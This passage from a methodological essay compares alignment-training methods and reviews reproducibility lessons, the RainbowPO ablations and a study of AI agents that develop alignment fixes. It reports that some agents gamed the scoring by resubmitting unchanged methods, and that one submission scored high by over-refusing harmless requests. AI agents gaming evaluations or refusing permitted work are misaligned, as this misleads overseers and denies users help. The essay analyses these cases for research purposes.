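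A more basic difficulty is that experts are losing their advantage over models. In 2022, the model scored more than 20 points below the estimated expert level on MMLU, but current models roughly match that level by themselves. Researchers can recreate the gap by testing an older model, hiding information from the supervisors or limiting their time. They can also use problems where a computer can check the answer, such as code or formal proofs, so the test doesn't depend on human experts.

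Each of these changes makes the test less like the situation it is meant to represent. Someone with five minutes to read a story lacks time, but someone supervising a much more capable model may not understand its work well enough to judge it, however long they have. Results from weaker models also may not apply to stronger ones. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Engels and others that tested oversight in four games, including debate and a search for hidden flaws in code. In all four, oversight succeeded less often as the supervised system became stronger.

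## Proposals for shared test designs

Sandwiching gives researchers a better judge, but they still have to decide which arms to run, how much to tune each one and what to report. Researchers in two other areas of machine learning faced the same questions in 2017, and some of their answers apply to alignment training.

### Image generators and simulated robots

A generative adversarial network (GAN) learns to produce images by training one network to imitate real pictures and another to spot the imitations. In *Are GANs Created Equal?*, Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017) compared seven of the many proposed variants, using the same network architecture for all but one. For each variant and each of four image datasets, they tried 100 random combinations of settings, then retrained the best combination with 50 random seeds. Repeating the study would take about 6.85 years on a single graphics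 processor.

The ranking depended on the dataset. WGAN-GP had the best score of the seven on celebrity faces and the worst on handwritten digits. Lucic and colleagues conclude that no variant consistently beat a loss from the original GAN paper. That conclusion is slightly too strong, since WGAN had a better average score than that loss on all four datasets, though by a negligible margin on one.

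The tuning budget also mattered, because a worse variant with many trials could beat a better one with few. The researchers therefore recommend reporting the expected score for a given number of trials as well as the best score. To estimate it for a budget of ten trials, one draws ten of the 100 existing runs at random, notes the best score, repeats this thousands of times and averages the results. Spangher and colleagues tried 27 combinations of settings per algorithm, so they could plot expected score against number of trials without any more training.

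In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) studied algorithms that control simulated robots, including PPO. They ran PPO's predecessor, TRPO, ten times with identical settings and different seeds, then split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' average learning curves differed significantly (p = 0.0016). The runs could have been split in 126 ways, so this result shows that different seeds alone can produce a significant difference, but not how often they do.

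Software also made a large difference. With the same settings, three public implementations of TRPO scored 1,939, 834 and 205 on a running task. The choice of task could reverse a ranking. On the running task, the order from best to worst was DDPG, ACKTR, PPO and TRPO, and on a hopping task it was the reverse.

Henderson and colleagues recommend using many seeds, testing differences for significance, and publishing all settings and code for the baselines as well as the new method. Researchers should also check that a baseline reaches its originally reported score. This check might have caught many of the low baselines that Chandak and colleagues later found in work on language models. Researchers should also watch what the trained system does, because in one swimming task an algorithm could earn a respectable score by curling up and flailing instead of swimming.

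Researchers have since built shared software for such comparisons. *StudioGAN* (2022) provides a common benchmark and a library of parts for assembling 30 existing GANs. *AlignTune* (Lyngkhoi, Chawla et al., 2026) offers one interface for SFT and RLHF-style training, and Li et al. and Gorbatovski et al. each tested many losses under a common protocol. Shared code removes differences between implementations, but it also spreads faults to everyone who uses it, as happened with DeepSpeed's missing gradients. AlignTune can run on either of two underlying packages, so users could check a result by repeating it on the other.

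### Which additions to DPO help

Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2025), in *RainbowPO*, sorted the changes made by more than ten DPO variants into seven components and tested them on Llama 3 8B Instruct. They then combined three components into a new method, RainbowPO:

- Length normalization divides an answer's log-probability by its length, as SimPO does.
- A mixed reference combines DPO's reference model with SimPO's fixed margin.
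- Contextual scaling weights each pair according to how uncertain the reference model is about its answers.

The table shows how much each component changed the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, in percentage points. For the middle column, Zhao and colleagues added the components in the order listed and changed the learning-rate warm-up before adding the last one.

| Component | Added alone to DPO | Added in sequence | Lost when removed from RainbowPO |
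|---|---|---|---|
| Length normalization | 2.4 | 2.4 | 6.0 |
| Mixed reference | −1.7 | 3.2 | 1.1 |
| Contextual scaling | −0.7 | 3.1 | 3.1 |

A component's contribution depends on what else is in the method. The mixed reference hurt plain DPO but helped once length normalization was added. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, removing the mixed reference from the finished method raised the score slightly. Rejection sampling, a way of choosing which answers go into the pairs, raised plain DPO's score by a point but lowered the score by a point when combined with length normalization. The test prompts alone give each score a standard error of about 0.8 points, so some of the smaller effects could be noise.

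The paper's headline gain, from 22.9 to 51.7 percent, is measured against the model before any of this training. With tuning, plain DPO reached 43.7 percent and SimPO 48.4, so RainbowPO added 8 points to DPO and about 3 to SimPO. After a single pass through the data, it was level with SimPO. Zhao and colleagues also used AlpacaEval 2 to choose settings, so the final score is probably a little too high. Their approach is still more informative than another comparison of named methods, because it shows which parts overlap.

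### A common measure for ten alignment failures

In August 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study with several features that a shared test would need. AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 developed training methods against ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each attempt could train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one processor and could not use a stronger model's answers.

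For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the distance to a perfect score the training had covered:

$$\text{share closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

A rise from 0.5 to 0.8 closes 60 percent of the gap to a perfect score, and so does a rise from 0.8 to 0.92. The measure therefore puts benchmarks with different starting scores on one scale. Unlike Burns and colleagues' measure, it uses a perfect score as the ceiling, which a small model may not be able to reach.

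Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the overall score was the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each. This penalizes uneven progress, and a method that made no progress on one benchmark scored zero overall. The best sycophancy method closed 68 percent of the gap on one benchmark and 33 percent on another but scored only 26 percent overall, which implies about 8 percent on the third.

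The best methods closed between 26 percent (for sycophancy) and 96 percent (for reward hacking) of the gap. The score allows a fair comparison of two methods for the same failure on the same model. It doesn't show that reward hacking is easier to fix than sycophancy, because the benchmarks differ and a perfect score may be harder to reach on some. The models also differed for several other failures, because the researchers chose models with plenty of room to improve.

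They also rejected methods that significantly reduced general ability, but the three tests for this had only 200 or 300 questions each, so a drop of around ten points could pass. All ten winning methods lowered scores for following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points.

### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures from 28 people with experience in AI safety research. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven.

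The people and the agents worked under very different conditions. Each person had up to eight hours to write a proposal for the research team to implement, and never saw results or could revise the proposal. The agents made roughly 150 attempts per failure, saw the scores and built on each other's work. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't a direct comparison.

Averaging can make the agents' lead over people look larger. In its summary, Anthropic reports that agents closed 85 percent of the gap on deception and people closed 20 percent. The agents' figure averages the final results of several runs, each the product of many attempts, while the human figure averages six single proposals. Claude's best method closed 82 percent of the gap. The summary describes that method as 20 percent better than the best human proposal, which means the best human proposal closed about 68 percent.

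Giving the agents and the human researchers the same number of scored attempts would be fairer, as would comparing the agents' first proposals with the researchers'. A comparison at equal cost would favour the agents, which cost about \$4 an hour to run, while the researchers received \$150.

### Repeated attempts at the same test

With 150 attempts, some of the winner's lead is probably luck, and some agents tried to exploit this. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a higher score by chance.

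Agents can also learn what a particular benchmark rewards, even if they never see its questions. In one experiment, a team worked on a single prompt-injection benchmark, which tests whether a model obeys instructions hidden in the data it processes. The team's best method closed 71 percent of the gap on that benchmark and 2 percent on a second, but widened it by 12 percent on a third. Chen and colleagues conclude that the method was specific to one benchmark, although it also closed 69 percent of the gap on a fourth. A larger experiment on jailbreaks gives stronger evidence that methods can be specific to a benchmark. Three teams each improved on their own benchmark, but their winning methods brought almost no average gain on the others.

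In the main experiments, the researchers kept one benchmark per failure hidden from the agents. The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark in all ten cases, so the gains were not just overfitting. But this doesn't show that later attempts were better than earlier ones. For deception and prompt injection, the researchers also used simulated conversations to audit methods from different parts of the ranking. A method from the middle of the ranking improved nearly as much as the winner.

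One of the study's rules would be useful for human researchers too. Before each training run, the agent had to write a short paper describing the method and the reasons for it, and could not change the paper after seeing the result. A second monitor checked that the code matched the description.

Agents could also make tuning more equal by searching equally hard for the best version of each kind of method. Chen and colleagues did this for sycophancy, with about 150 attempts per arm. The best SFT method closed 3 percent of the gap when the agents could create their own data, and 6 percent when they had to use public data. Allowing a KL term that trained the model toward a frozen copy of itself raised this to 17 percent, and allowing any method raised it to 23 percent. But each arm had only one search, so the smaller differences may not replicate.

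### A factorial example

None of the studies described so far independently varies the labeller, the algorithm and the use of principles in a single experiment. A factorial design would do this by training a model for every combination. For example, the labeller could be a human or an AI, the algorithm could be DPO on stored pairs or online reinforcement learning, and the labeller could either see a list of principles or be asked only which answer is better. People can follow written principles too, so all eight combinations make sense. All eight training runs would start from the same SFT model, and the labellers would judge the same pairs of answers.

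Here are some invented win rates against a fixed comparison model:

| Labels | Principles | DPO | Online reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Absent | 50% | 54% |
| Human | Present | 52% | 56% |
| AI | Absent | 46% | 50% |
| AI | Present | 56% | 60% |

Researchers can estimate the average effect of each choice by comparing four cells with the other four:

| Contrast | Calculation | What it estimates |
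|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 55 − 51 = 4 | The effect of online reinforcement learning, including its fresh answers |
| Principles | 56 − 50 = 6 | The effect of showing principles to the labeller |
| Labels | 53 − 53 = 0 | The effect of replacing people with an AI labeller |
| Labels and principles together | 10 − 2 = 8 | How much more the principles help an AI labeller than a human one |

The average effect of label source is zero, but that figure is misleading by itself because AI labels do four points worse than human labels without principles and four points better with them. A study that compared only the two usual combinations, human labels without principles and AI labels with principles, would find AI labels with principles six points ahead and might credit the lead to AI feedback.

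The design is also efficient because, as the textbook chapter *Factorial Designs at Two Levels* explains, every comparison uses all the subjects. With three final runs per cell, the average effect of each choice comes from comparing 12 models with the other 12. Changing one choice at a time would take 48 final runs instead of 24 to reach the same precision, and would miss the interaction between labels and principles. Interactions are harder to measure than average effects. If scores vary between retraining runs with a standard deviation of two points, the standard error is about 0.8 points for an average effect and 1.6 for the interaction in the table.

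Each cell also needs tuning. Nine trials could cover every combination of three learning rates and three KL penalties. The researchers would then train the best configuration three more times with new seeds and test only those three models on the final prompts. That makes 12 runs per cell, 96 for the eight cells, and 192 with a second starting model. Publishing the tuning scores would let readers see how each cell's result depends on the number of trials.

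Repeating runs with new seeds doesn't show how much the results depend on the wording of the principles, which made a large difference in Dhoot and colleagues' experiments. Testing this with a second list of principles would take another 48 runs per starting model. The team should also publish the cells, tuning ranges and planned contrasts before training, and ask another group to repeat the most important cells with different software.

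### Cost and model size

A design with 192 runs is practical for small models. Li ran more than that, as did Spangher and colleagues. At half an hour per run, as in Chen and colleagues' main experiments, the whole design would take 96 processor-hours, but it would take about 19 million processor-hours if each run used as much computing as DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

A common way to save money is to run only half the cells, but this can give wrong answers. In the example, suppose the researchers keep only these four cells:

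| Labels | Principles | Algorithm | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Present | DPO | 52% |
| AI | Absent | DPO | 46% |
| Human | Absent | Online reinforcement learning | 54% |
| AI | Present | Online reinforcement learning | 60% |

Online reinforcement learning now appears to lead by eight points, but its true average lead is four. The other four points come from the interaction between labels and principles.

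A better compromise is to run the full design on small models of at least two sizes, then repeat a few important cells on a large one. If an effect changes between the small sizes, we have little reason to expect it to hold at a larger size. Chen and colleagues found that the methods they studied still helped on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, which is encouraging. But they compared each method with an untrained model, so the ranking of the methods might change with size.

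### Methods that need different data

Another objection is that a shared dataset can't treat every method fairly, because online methods need new answers. Researchers can at least label stored and new answers by the same standard. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) does this with a single preference model, so its two datasets differ only in where the answers came from.

*SIMPLEMIX* (2025) keeps DPO fixed and varies the source of the answers. It reports that fresh answers work better for mathematics and code but worse for open-ended writing. Lanchantin and colleagues found large gains from fresh answers on chat, so the effect may depend on the kind of open-ended task. Adding online DPO to the factorial design would separate the effect of fresh answers from that of the algorithm, but it would require 48 more runs per starting model.

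When methods' needs can't be matched, researchers can run a recipe test, in which each team gets the same budget and chooses its own data. They can publish its ranking separately from the component test's ranking.

Comparisons between alignment methods can be unequal even when they use the same tests. *A Comprehensive Evaluation framework of Alignment Techniques for LLMs* (2025) tests several alignment strategies on two base models and six datasets. One strategy, granite-aligner, uses a model with only 2 billion parameters, so its low scores may reflect the model's size more than the strategy.

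### Tests that become targets

If a shared test becomes influential, developers will train for it. Organizers can guard against this by keeping the prompts private, limiting the number of scored submissions and replacing the prompts from time to time. Replacing the prompts makes it harder to compare results from different years, unless they also retest some older models.

A test also needs to measure side effects. In a larger experiment with a 32-billion-parameter model, Chen and colleagues' agents produced a submission that scored 48.0 on the combined safety measure, compared with 21.6 for the best accepted one. The researchers rejected the higher-scoring submission because it refused too many harmless requests, which they could detect only because they had planned to measure over-refusal.

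A shared benchmark can only cover failures that people already know how to measure, and much of alignment research involves tasks that are hard to supervise. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue that automating alignment research could therefore produce convincing but badly misleading safety assessments, even if the AI agents aren't trying to sabotage the work.

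### Models that outsiders cannot train

Some of the most relevant comparisons involve models that only their developers can train. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. On an audit covering ten failures, the best of more than 50 attempts closed 65 percent of the safety gap, compared with 72 percent for the released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. But Sonnet 5 had used the same audit to choose its best attempt, and the full training was meant to do more than fix those ten failures. Anthropic has released the study's software, so others can repeat the experiments on open models, but they can't repeat the one on Opus 4.8.

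An outside group could still run part of such a test. The developer would train the arms, and the outside group would write the test prompts, keep them secret and score the models. Chen and colleagues used a similar separation within their own study, where the agents submitted trained models and got back only overall scores. The outside group would also need to inspect the training code and logs, because test scores can't show whether the arms differed only in the way the developer described. If it could test only released models, it could rank the developers' complete recipes but couldn't tell which training method caused the differences.
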